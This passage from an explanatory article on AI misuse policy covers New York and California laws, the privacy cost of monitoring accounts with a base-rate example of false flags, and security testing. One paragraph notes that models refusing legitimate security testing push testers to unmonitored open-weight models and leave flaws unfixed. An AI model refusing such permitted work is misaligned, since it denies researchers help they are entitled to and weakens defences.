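New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the December deadline. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

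These rules mostly concern severe accidents and attacks. California's law, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A stolen drone design or a network of fake news sites falls far below that threshold. A developer could meet its reporting duties and still miss most of the operations in Anthropic's report. The audits could help if they test how well a company detects misuse, but whether they will depends on standards that don't exist yet.

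People who misuse agents are subject to older laws on hacking, fraud and trade secrets. These laws apply whether or not the offender used AI, as long as a court can reach the offender. Neither group of laws does much about someone who runs an open-weight model at home until that person harms someone.

### The cost to privacy and security research

Account monitoring requires a developer to keep and examine conversations. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store none of their content, which is valuable to a law firm or a hospital. The platform for virus researchers used such an agreement to hide its activity. Anthropic now argues that a developer must retain at least some data to offer advanced biological abilities safely. It also described a 30-day review of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. Investigators found about 35 research efforts, most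 of them ordinary civilian science, so they examined a lot of innocent work to find a few worrying projects.

When misuse is rare, even fairly accurate monitoring can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of a developer's million users are spies, and its monitoring flags 90% of the spies and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 spies and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Automatic bans would be indefensible at that rate, and human review would expose thousands of innocent people's conversations. A developer can reduce the harm by having software combine several signals before a person reads anything, deleting data after a fixed period and letting users appeal.

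Security researchers are especially likely to trigger false alarms because they make the same requests as attackers. If a model refuses to help test a company's defences, the tester may switch to an open-weight model with no monitoring, or leave a flaw for someone else to find. A good reputation doesn't prove that a user is well-intentioned. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted.

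Proof of permission is a better basis for allowing security testing than a job title. A developer could ask a tester to show that a network's owner has agreed to the test, then limit the agent to that network. This would suit companies that hire professional testers. It would be less helpful to independent researchers who examine software on their own computers, where there may be no network owner to ask. Those researchers have found many of the flaws that other people need fixed.
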